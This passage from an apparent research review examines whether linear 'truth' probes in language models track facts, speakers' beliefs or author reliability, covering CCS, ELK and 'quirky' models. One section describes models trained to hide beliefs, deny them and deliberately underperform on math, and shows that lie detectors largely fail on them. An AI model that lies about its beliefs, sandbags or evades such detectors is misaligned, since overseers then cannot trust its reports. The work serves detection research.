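Another possibility is that the activations reflect how likely the model is to know the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of question-only probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its mean activations on trivia questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. This direction also predicted success on questions built from fixed templates, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" Questions in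 such a set all share the same style and kind of presupposition, so neither can reveal whether the author is truthful.

On these factual questions, the direction did better than the models' own stated confidence and better than classifiers that used only the question's text. Scores along the direction were also strongly related to whether a model answered "I don't know", which suggests that it partly measures confidence. The direction did not generalize to GSM8K, a set of math word problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also finds that linear probes on a model's activations before it answers can predict how difficult people find a question.

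These results show that a probe can predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, without any sign of who is speaking. The question-only probe is therefore weak evidence that Alpaca represents a truthful persona. The persona explanation could still hold for TruthfulQA, where many errors are popular falsehoods rather than gaps in knowledge.

### An arithmetic world with truthful and untruthful agents

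To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues needed training data in which they controlled who was truthful. They wrote equations of the form "agent | x op y = z", where "agent" is the name of whoever produced the equation. Each invented operator has two meanings, one of which they randomly chose to be true. If the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, an agent who uses the true meaning writes "3 op 2 = 5" and an agent who uses the false one writes "3 op 2 = 1". They then trained a small four-layer language model from scratch on these equations.

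The first experiment had four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In one version, agents A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, while C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. The probe used the activation over the equals sign to predict whether the model would give the true answer. It did better, and its results varied much less, when the data contained a group of generally truthful agents.

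The second experiment tested how the model extends what it has learned about an agent. Agents A, B and C appeared with all four operators, but D, E, F and G appeared with only the first three. D was untruthful about all three, and G was truthful about them. When A and B were truthful throughout and C was untruthful throughout, the model produced true answers for G on the fourth operator and false answers for D.

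In the version without a truthful group, A was truthful only about operators 1 and 2, B only about 3 and 4, and C only about 2 and 4. When answering as G, the model now tended to give false answers on operator 4. It had generalized from A, the agent most similar to G, who matched G on operators 1 and 2 but was untruthful about operator 4.

An earlier version of the paper, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), also describes probes trained to read the answers themselves from the activation over the equals sign. For the untruthful agent D, one probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time and another recovered the false answer 96% of the time. For the truthful agent G, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached only about 46% and 25%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then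 picks the one that suits the persona. So in this small model, probes could still recover the true answer when the speaker was untruthful. Whether a probe follows the facts or the speaker would depend on the labels used to train it.

The researchers chose the true meanings in the arithmetic world at random, so truth there is only what the truthful agents have in common. If they swapped the labels "true" and "false" in the first experiment, C and D would become the truthful group and the structure of the data would be the same. The experiments show that a model can find a group of like-minded authors and extend their behavior to new subjects, but they cannot show that a model needs such groups to learn the truth about the real world, where true statements also fit together for other reasons.

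Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on contradictory text that gave no indication of its source. Each mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give each solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the errors came from one false rule that applied to every problem of the same type, it gave the correct solution 49%, so it had no preference for the truth. The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters, although the correct answer did receive more probability than one false rule of a different design.

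These models are small, and Krestnikov tested their outputs, not their activations. Still, the results suggest that true statements can gain a slight advantage even when authors don't fall into groups, if the errors are haphazard. A consistent false doctrine such as Ptolemaic astronomy would not be at a disadvantage. A model might need other evidence to tell it apart from the truth, such as the kind of author who believes it.

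### How a truth direction could arise from co-occurrence

Ravfogel and colleagues show how a truth direction could arise because false statements tend to appear together, even if truthful authors had no distinctive style. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and present it as a simple way to make the persona hypothesis precise.

To check that the tendency exists, they used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled how certain it was that each event happened. Of the events that annotators were certain about, 2.1% were labeled as not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. This is indirect evidence, because an article that correctly reports that a meeting did not take place adds to the count without making a false statement.

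Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy model that reads texts of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random. A model that has noticed an error in the first attribute should therefore be less confident about the second. If there are very many possible attributes, the average amount by which this improves its predictions is

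H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per prediction.

The benefit peaks at 1 bit when half of the texts are true. It falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true, but this was still enough for a truth direction to develop in training.

The simplest version of the toy model has a single layer, and its circuit can be worked out in full. The model first learns which attribute belongs to each subject. It then learns to subtract the attribute in the text from the one it predicted. The two cancel out if they match, but otherwise both remain and make the activation vector longer. A normalization step, common in language models, then rescales every vector to the same length.

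This rescaling creates the truth direction. Suppose the activation also contains a fixed component of size 1. After a true statement, nothing else is left, so rescaling the vector to length 1 doesn't change the component. After a false statement with a remainder of length 2, the whole vector has length √5, so rescaling shrinks the component to about 0.45. A linear probe can then separate true from false by the component's size. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could do this before the rescaling. The rescaling also makes the model more confident in its next answer after a true statement than after a false one.

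This circuit compares a claim with what the model has memorized, and no part of it identifies an author. In the toy world, what the model has memorized is the attribute that appears most often with the subject. A direction that arose this way would therefore match common opinion wherever the training text repeats a common error.

In a version with 512 subjects where 99% of the texts were true, the model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of training examples, but it was still just as confident after a false statement as after a true one. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around when the model began to lower its confidence after false statements. When every training text was true, no truth direction appeared with 512 subjects.

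Larger models only partly fit the account. Ravfogel and colleagues studied copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved at different points in training. The table shows how many facts each copy could complete and how accurately a linear probe detected whether the statements before the final one were true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
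| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 (end) | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorization rose faster at first, but there was no abrupt second phase. The researchers also found no evidence that normalization creates the truth direction in Pythia. The toy circuit therefore shows one way a truth direction could arise, but real models may form one differently.

In another test, the pretrained model Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false statements than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations at layer 11 tended to raise this probability again. This suggests that the direction has some effect on how much the model relies on its own knowledge after misleading text.

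We cannot tell from the toy model whether that role concerns the statement or the author. One hidden variable determines whether both of its statements are true, so a probe that detects an error in the first statement also detects an unreliable text. The Pythia results are more informative because the probe used the activations at the final statement to recover whether the *earlier* ones had been true. Pythia's activations therefore carry some information about the reliability of the surrounding text. An ordinary truth probe, trained on single statements, may or may not detect that information.

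### Learning less from unreliable sources

An author's reliability could also affect how much a model learns from a text during training. For example, a model might learn more from Wikipedia than from 4chan posts because Wikipedia is more useful for predicting other texts. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

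Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a language model on definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, which stood for a reliable source and an unreliable one. Separate training documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". These answers always matched the definitions with the reliable tag and never matched those with the unreliable tag.

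The second stage of training used correct definitions of new aliases, without any questions and answers to check them against. A third of the definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag and a third a new tag. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly who an alias was. But on the direct test, definitions with the new tag worked even better than those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

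They also varied how consistently each tag followed its usual pattern. When the tags did so for only half of the people, the model ignored them. When they did so for 95%, the model learned more from false definitions with the reliable tag than from correct definitions with the unreliable one, so the source mattered more than whether the definition fitted the other evidence.

The model does not seem to retrieve a definition's source when it later uses the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the tag from the model's activations while it answered a question about an alias. The probes failed with the standard word order, in which the tag came first, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The researchers suspect that the tag instead affects the training updates. An update on a definition with the reliable tag changed the model in a direction more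 similar to an update on the matching questions and answers than an update with the unreliable tag did.

On this account, reliable authors influence what a model comes to believe, but the truth direction does not detect authors. A model could learn more from reliable sources in training, store what it learned without recording the source, and then represent a statement as true regardless of who makes it.

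### A true statement from an unreliable author

It is hard to tell a direction for reliable authors from a direction for truth using isolated statements. Suppose reliable authors make true statements 90% of the time, unreliable ones do so 10% of the time, and both are equally common. The probability that an author is reliable is then 90% after a single true statement and 10% after a single false one. A direction that represented this probability would perfectly separate the true and false statements in standard training data. But if an author makes three false statements and then a true one, the odds that the author is reliable are only 1 to 81. A direction for reliable authors would place that last statement on the false side, unlike a direction for truth.

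The Ptolemaic astronomer is a useful example because he is wrong about the Sun but right about the Moon. Suppose he has already made several false claims. The table shows where two more statements should fall.

| What the direction carries | "The Moon goes round the Earth" | "The Sun goes round the Earth" |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, or the credence of a model that knows them | True | False |
| What the astronomer believes | True | True |
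| Whether the author is reliable | False | False |
| A mixture of the statement's truth and the author's reliability | Less clearly true than on its own | False |

A direction for reliable authors therefore differs from a direction for the speaker's belief, and the two give opposite results for both statements. A test needs both kinds of statement, because a direction for the facts would give the same result as one for the astronomer's beliefs on the statement about the Moon, and the same result as one for his reliability on the statement about the Sun.

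The persona hypothesis explains how a model could learn to separate truth from falsehood, but a statement probe need not detect the author's reliability. A model that learned the distinction from groups of authors could still represent the truth of each statement separately. The co-occurrence account fits the mixture best. The toy circuit compares each claim with memory, but it averages over the earlier tokens, so a previous falsehood would probably still affect the result. The experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which concern learning, suggest that a model would learn less from the astronomer if he stated a new fact, but they imply little about how the model represents a fact it already knows.

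Von Klinski and colleagues come close to running the required test. They place true and false answers after the same prompt for an unreliable character, and many earlier probes fail to separate the two. A direction that represented only the author's reliability would give both answers similar scores, while one that represented the character's beliefs would score the false answer higher. But the failures may have nothing to do with authors, because many of these probes also responded to how likely an answer was or whether it followed an instruction. A new linear probe did separate the answers, so the activations still distinguish true statements from false ones when the speaker is unreliable.

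Models' behavior is a poor guide here, because they don't always discount unreliable sources even when told to. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions, showed them another predictor's answer and told them how often that predictor was right. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer even when the predictor's stated accuracy was 0%, which should have led them to rule that answer out.

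A cleaner test would keep the statement the same and change only its author. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) does this for credibility ratings, attributing the same meaningless sentences to a particle physicist or to a spiritual leader. Researchers could adapt this design by using statements that the model knows to be true or false and replacing the ratings with a truth probe. This would measure how far changing the author alone can move a statement's representation along the truth direction.

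## Do probes report a character's opinion instead of the model's knowledge?

A probe trained on labeled statements might learn to report the model's knowledge, or to predict what the labelers would think. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem before most of the research on truth directions. Its example is an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond.

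### A translator or a simulator

The SmartVault contains a predictor, an AI model that predicts what the vault's camera would show after any sequence of actions. The system carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. A bad plan can produce a video that looks good, for example if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. But a predictor that correctly predicts the misleading video must have information about the tampering somewhere in its computations, so the owners want to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

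To do this, they train a reporter, an added component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They can train it only on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do well in training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
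- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

In the simple cases, the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss, so the data can't determine which one training will produce. If the labelers make errors, the simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes. The reporters differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, in which case the simulator answers that the diamond is safe and the translator answers that it is gone.

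The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one possible remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. When the video looks the same, the translator's answer still depends on whether the diamond is there, while the simulator's does not. But a reporter could also earn this reward by randomizing its answers.

A linear probe is a very simple reporter. If it is a direct translator, the model-belief reading is correct for it. If it is a human simulator, it fits a version of the speaker-belief reading in which the speaker is a typical labeler. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself, but the model's activations may already contain a person's likely opinion, because a language model has to predict what people write. The probe would then only have to find that opinion.

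### Contrast-consistent search

Human labels are what make the simulator attractive, so one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose. Burns and colleagues were concerned that models trained to imitate people reproduce human errors, and that models trained to earn high ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. They therefore searched for knowledge in the activations. The method has five steps:

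1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and save their activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and divide by the standard deviation, then do the same for "No". Otherwise, the most obvious difference between the two copies would be their last word.
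4. Fit a linear probe that assigns a probability to each copy, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
5. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and take the answer to be "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

In step 4, training minimizes the loss given earlier, summed over all questions:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe that gives both answers a probability of 0.9 contradicts itself, and its loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

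The method still needs some known answers, because a probe that labels true answers false and false answers true fits as well as a correct one. Researchers check the probe against the known answers and reverse its labels if it scores below 50%.

CCS relies on the idea that a model's credences should roughly obey the laws of probability. If a model is 90% confident that cats are mammals, it should be 10% confident that they are not. Burns hoped that few other features of a model's activations would behave this way, so that the search would find the model's knowledge, or at least a short list of candidates that included it.

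### Any yes-or-no property will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any binary property of a question, some probe detects that property and has the lowest possible CCS loss (Theorem 1). A probe can therefore minimize the loss without detecting knowledge.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be anything, such as having an even number of letters. Now take the probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss is zero because

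1 − p⁺ − p⁻ = 1 − h(q) − (1 − h(q)) = 0.

The second term is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always 0. The probe's final answer is

[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] / 2 = h(q).

A probe that outputs "Yes" exactly when a question has an even number of letters can achieve a CCS loss of almost zero. (It can't reach exactly zero because a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1.) The loss compares only the two copies of the same question, so it would not penalize a probe for outputting "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

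Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect probes. Replacing p with 1 − p for both copies of a question flips the probe's answer, so any probe can be turned into one that gives any other set of answers with the same loss. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.2 and 0.9, and the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1. The theorem uses a corrected loss that treats an output near 1 as just as confident as an output near 0, which the original loss does not.

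The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. For example, a linear probe can't count letters unless the model's activations already contain the count in a usable form. Levinstein and Herrmann had found CCS probes with almost perfect losses and poor accuracy, but their result didn't show what such probes detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other features to the text and checked whether CCS found those instead.

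### Banana, Shed and Alice

Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each CCS probe from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with two standard methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. K-means sorts the same differences into two clusters.

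In the first experiment, each movie review appeared in a pair of texts, one calling it positive and the other negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, with the words added. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

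These CCS probes must have detected more than the word "Banana". Both copies of a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would give them the same output and have a high loss. According to Theorem 1, a successful probe must respond to a combination of the label and the word. For example, its output could be high for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana", and low for the other two combinations.

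The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt contained a description of Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, the review, and either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is", followed by one of the two labels. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. A single mention of her opinion was enough in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, an older Google model. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar result.

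Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may have nothing to do with Alice's beliefs. A probe that checked whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched would give the same results. A control could state Alice's view without either word, for example by saying that she would happily watch the movie again. The probe might also be detecting which label the model predicts will come next, because everyone in the prompt copies Alice and the next speaker will probably give her answer too.

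The third experiment avoids the matching words. Alice sorts short texts by topic, choosing between two options such as "Company" and "Animal". The prompt contains three worked examples in which she answers correctly except when the topic is a company, and it explains that she always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The probe then classifies a new example that ends with Alice choosing an option. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company, though CCS still did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly identified companies correctly.

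This result is weaker evidence for the speaker-belief reading than it may seem. Alice knows that the text is about a company and chooses the wrong answer on purpose, so a probe that follows her answer follows what she says, not what she believes. The final sentence also only reports that "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice would say that, the report is accurate, and even a probe that followed the facts might mark it as true. The effect also didn't appear in the other two models. In T5-11B, the probes mostly learned to tell companies from everything else, and in the instruction-trained version they identified the topics correctly.

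Small changes to the prompt also affected the results when nobody in it held a false opinion. On TruthfulQA questions, all three methods did better in Chinchilla when the prompt told the reader to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. One possible explanation is that the probes track a speaker's belief and the instructions suggest a more careful speaker, but the instructions might also just make the task clearer.

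### How many features behave like beliefs?

Burns had anticipated that a model might have several belief-like features, such as one for its own view and one for what a person would say. If there are only a few, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own view. To help tell them apart, Burns suggested using questions that are too hard for any person. On these questions, a feature for human opinion should fall near the midpoint between true and false, while one for the knowledge of a more capable model could fall close to either end.

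Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Stricter consistency tests might not isolate the model's own knowledge, because other people's beliefs are often consistent too. Burns's test with hard questions would also fail to rule out the beliefs of a fictional expert whom the model represents as knowing as much as it does. Neither side has counted these features, so the disagreement rests on arguments about which ones would help a model predict text.

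There is better evidence that prominence matters. PCA has no consistency requirement, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that its predictions matched those of CCS more often than would be expected from two independent methods with the same accuracies. CCS may therefore work mainly because contrast pairs make certain features prominent, sometimes including truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested more realistic distractions in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. In one test, solutions to math problems varied both in whether they were correct and in whether they agreed with the user. This made every method less accurate, whereas varying the tense of a sentence made almost no difference. On a set of political claims, most methods detected political leaning instead of factual accuracy, even though the prompt was about accuracy. One of the methods was a probe trained with labels,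 but only on Marks and Tegmark's comparisons of numbers. Training a probe with labels on an easy subject therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore distractions in a harder one.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, got a more encouraging result. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". They used 12 sets of questions and eight open models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and trained each model on each set separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, such as these:

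| Question | When Bob's answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | It lies east of the prime meridian |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this sum correct? | Its first digit is one too high |

Given "25 + 31 = 66", for example, a quirky model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

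The researchers trained a probe on prompts that named Alice, using her correct answers as labels. In these prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probe on prompts that named Bob, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the probe's scores perfectly matched the truth, and 0 would mean that they perfectly matched Bob's answers.

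In the middle layers, the probes usually continued to report the correct answer even when the model was about to give Bob's. In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not switch to the model's correct output when applied to Alice's prompts. In the later layers, the probes were less predictable and sometimes followed the output, which is plausible because those layers come just before the model produces its next word.

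A researcher who has only trusted examples can't check which layers work well on untrusted ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing on the trusted examples. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its advantage over guessing (0.50) is 0.40, so they would choose the earliest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88.

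They measured success by the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 89% of the gap between them. A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing. On this test, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. The table compares several methods on this harder test.

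| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Difference of means, with labels | Alice's easy ones | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All, including Bob's | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All, including Bob's | 36% |

The questions about hemispheres are especially informative because they ask what Bob thinks, for example "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" Bob's rule makes the answer yes, so "yes" is also literally correct. Yet the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on these questions, so it mostly followed geography. This counts against the speaker-belief reading, at least for a speaker like Bob.

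### Why the labeled probes did better

Labels partly explain why the two sets of experiments differ. Suppose the sentiment of a movie review moves the difference between two paired activations by 1 unit up or down along one axis, and Alice's opinion moves it by 3 units along another. The variance is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second, so the first principal component follows Alice's opinion. If we instead label the reviews and use the difference of means, Alice's opinion averages out in both groups because it is random. This leaves a direction of (2, 0), which follows the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments.

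That argument doesn't apply to the quirky models. The labeled probes there were trained without Bob's prompts, so the labels could not have taught them to ignore him. The choice of training data probably helped too, because Alice's prompts contain no prominent disagreement between speakers for a probe to find. Even the methods without labels rarely followed Bob when trained on Alice's questions alone, but their results became much worse when the training data also included Bob's questions.

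Varying the wording of the prompts had a similar effect. In Mistral 7B, one of the eight models, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a set used the same template and none of it when the templates varied. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. The wording of a question carries no information about the answer, but it can account for much of the variation in the activations, and a method without labels has no basis for ignoring that variation.

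The two groups also gave their models false answers in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues wrote Alice's answers or habits into the prompt, where the model could represent them like any other text. Mallen and colleagues put only Bob's name in the prompt and taught the model his rules through training. A probe could keep tracking the truth in the second case because the model computes Bob's answer separately from the correct one, or only after working out the correct one. The difference between the middle and later layers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

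### Does anyone believe what Bob says?

Bob has almost no character. The models learn only his name and his answers to one kind of question, and nothing connects these answers to other beliefs he might hold. If Bob believed that Sydney was in the Northern Hemisphere, he should expect it to be cold there in January. Mallen and colleagues trained the models to give Bob's answers but did not test whether they drew such conclusions. The models may only be applying a different rule when his name appears.

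The training method also somewhat affects how well probes recover the truth. By default, the researchers used LoRA, which restricts how a model's weights can change and so might leave its existing knowledge in place and add a correction near the output. When they instead allowed all the weights to change, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for LoRA on the same models. The difference-of-means probe fell from 68% to 57%. Most of the result therefore held under the heavier training.

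After Slocum and colleagues trained false claims into their models, the standard truth direction mostly classified those claims as true. Training on Bob's answers did not have this effect on the probes in the middle layers. One explanation is that Slocum and colleagues changed what the model takes to be true, while Mallen and colleagues changed only what it says when the prompt contains a certain name. But the experiments also used different models, questions and probes, so we can't confirm this by comparing them.

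If that explanation is right, Bob is a reasonable stand-in for a model that knows the answer and has learned to say something else, but a poor one for a speaker who sincerely believes a falsehood. Experiments on the quirky models also can't show whether probes track the facts or the model's beliefs, because the probes were meant to recover correct answers that the models already knew.

A simpler safeguard may be to detect unusual probe scores without trying to recover the truth. Mallen and colleagues combined the probe scores from every layer, recorded their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions and flagged answers that departed from it. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average. It worked less well on question sets where the model had not fully learned Bob's mistakes, so it wasn't just detecting Bob's name.

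### Models with verified hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say something false need not be lying, because it may have come to believe the falsehood or learned to produce the words without believing they are false. They examined seven families of earlier models trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. It is similarly unclear whether the quirky models believe their false answers are false.

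The researchers built their own 13 models from two versions of Qwen, an open model, each with 27 billion parameters. They first gave the model a prompt that described a secret and told it to deny it. They collected its responses, including its written reasoning, and discarded those in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They then lightly edited the remaining responses and trained the model on them without the prompt.

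One of these models believes that the user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form "contente", and its reasoning attributes this choice to the user's gender. If the user asks directly what their gender is, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the answer but should deny it, and then replies that it has no such information.

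Because the training data included written reasoning, the models might have learned only to write such reasoning. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested them on new tasks where the secret was relevant but not mentioned in the question. Models with a secret about gender behaved as intended in 60% of cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. Models that secretly did badly at math on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions. Bob's mistakes have not been tested this way.

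The researchers then compared how well detectors worked on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The Apollo probe is trained on activations from factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. The third detector uses no activations, only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

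| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from where the detectors set the threshold between lies and honest answers. The Apollo probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its fixed threshold barely separated the two. A separate model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the secret.

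The detectors had also learned from simple facts, such as which country a city is in, but were tested on denials about the user's gender or the model's own habits. To separate the effect of this unfamiliar kind of lie from the effect of training the secret into the model, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the original prompt about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they already had trouble with this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that it failed on the trained models because of the training.

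These results limit how much we can conclude from Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to identify correct answers and tested each one on the same kind of question it was trained on. The detectors here were meant to pick up signs of lying and had to work on a new subject. Nobody applied an ordinary truth direction to these models, so the detectors' failure doesn't show that one would follow a model's denials instead of its hidden beliefs.

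Better tests face a circular problem, which Cooney and colleagues also describe. To prove that a model secretly believes something, researchers need a way to reveal the belief, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore evaluate a new detector only on lies that another method can expose.

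## When a text or a conversation partner asserts something, does the direction accept it?

The false answers in the experiments on Alice and Bob belonged to a named character. Most text makes claims without naming anyone, and later sentences may depend on those claims. Suppose a model reads "December is not during the winter for New York" and then "In New York, days are shortest in December". The second sentence is true, but an author who thinks December falls in summer would probably reject it. The claim about winter should therefore lower the second sentence's score if the direction represents the author's belief, and leave it unchanged if the direction represents the facts.

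Schouten and colleagues built a test from pairs like this one. They call the claim about winter the premise and the sentence about short days the hypothesis. They score the hypothesis on its own, after a text that affirms the premise, and after a text that denies the premise.

### What a denial should do

The score could represent several kinds of belief. A *prior belief*, P(H), ignores the text. A *conditional belief*, P(H | Q), assumes that whatever the text declares about the premise is right. A *marginal belief* relies on the model's own view of the premise, by adding up the case where the premise is true and the case where it is false:

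P(H and Q is true) + P(H and Q is false).

By the laws of probability, this sum equals P(H), so a perfectly coherent model would not change its score when a text merely mentioned the premise. A real model might, if the mention brought in information the model had stored but not used. Even then, the score should be the same whether the text called the premise correct or incorrect.

Schouten and colleagues turn these expectations into two error scores. Let s be the probe's score for the hypothesis alone, a its score after the affirmed premise and d its score after the denied one. Then

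E3 = max[(d − s) / (a − s), 0] and E4 = |d − a| / |a − s|.

E3 is high when the probe does not behave like a conditional belief, and E4 is high when the probe does not behave like a marginal one. Both are divided by a − s, the effect of the affirmed premise, so that researchers can compare probes that react strongly with probes that react weakly.

In an invented example, the hypothesis scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after the affirmed premise, an effect of 0.3. The table shows what different scores after the denial would mean.

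| Score after the denial | E3 | E4 | What the denial did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.67 | Reversed the premise's effect |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Removed the effect |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Removed most of the effect |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Made no difference |

A model should produce one of the top two rows if it accepts the premise as the text states it, and the bottom row if it relies on its own belief about the premise. E3 and E4 always add up to at least 1, so no probe can do well on both.

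### Science facts and unseen pictures

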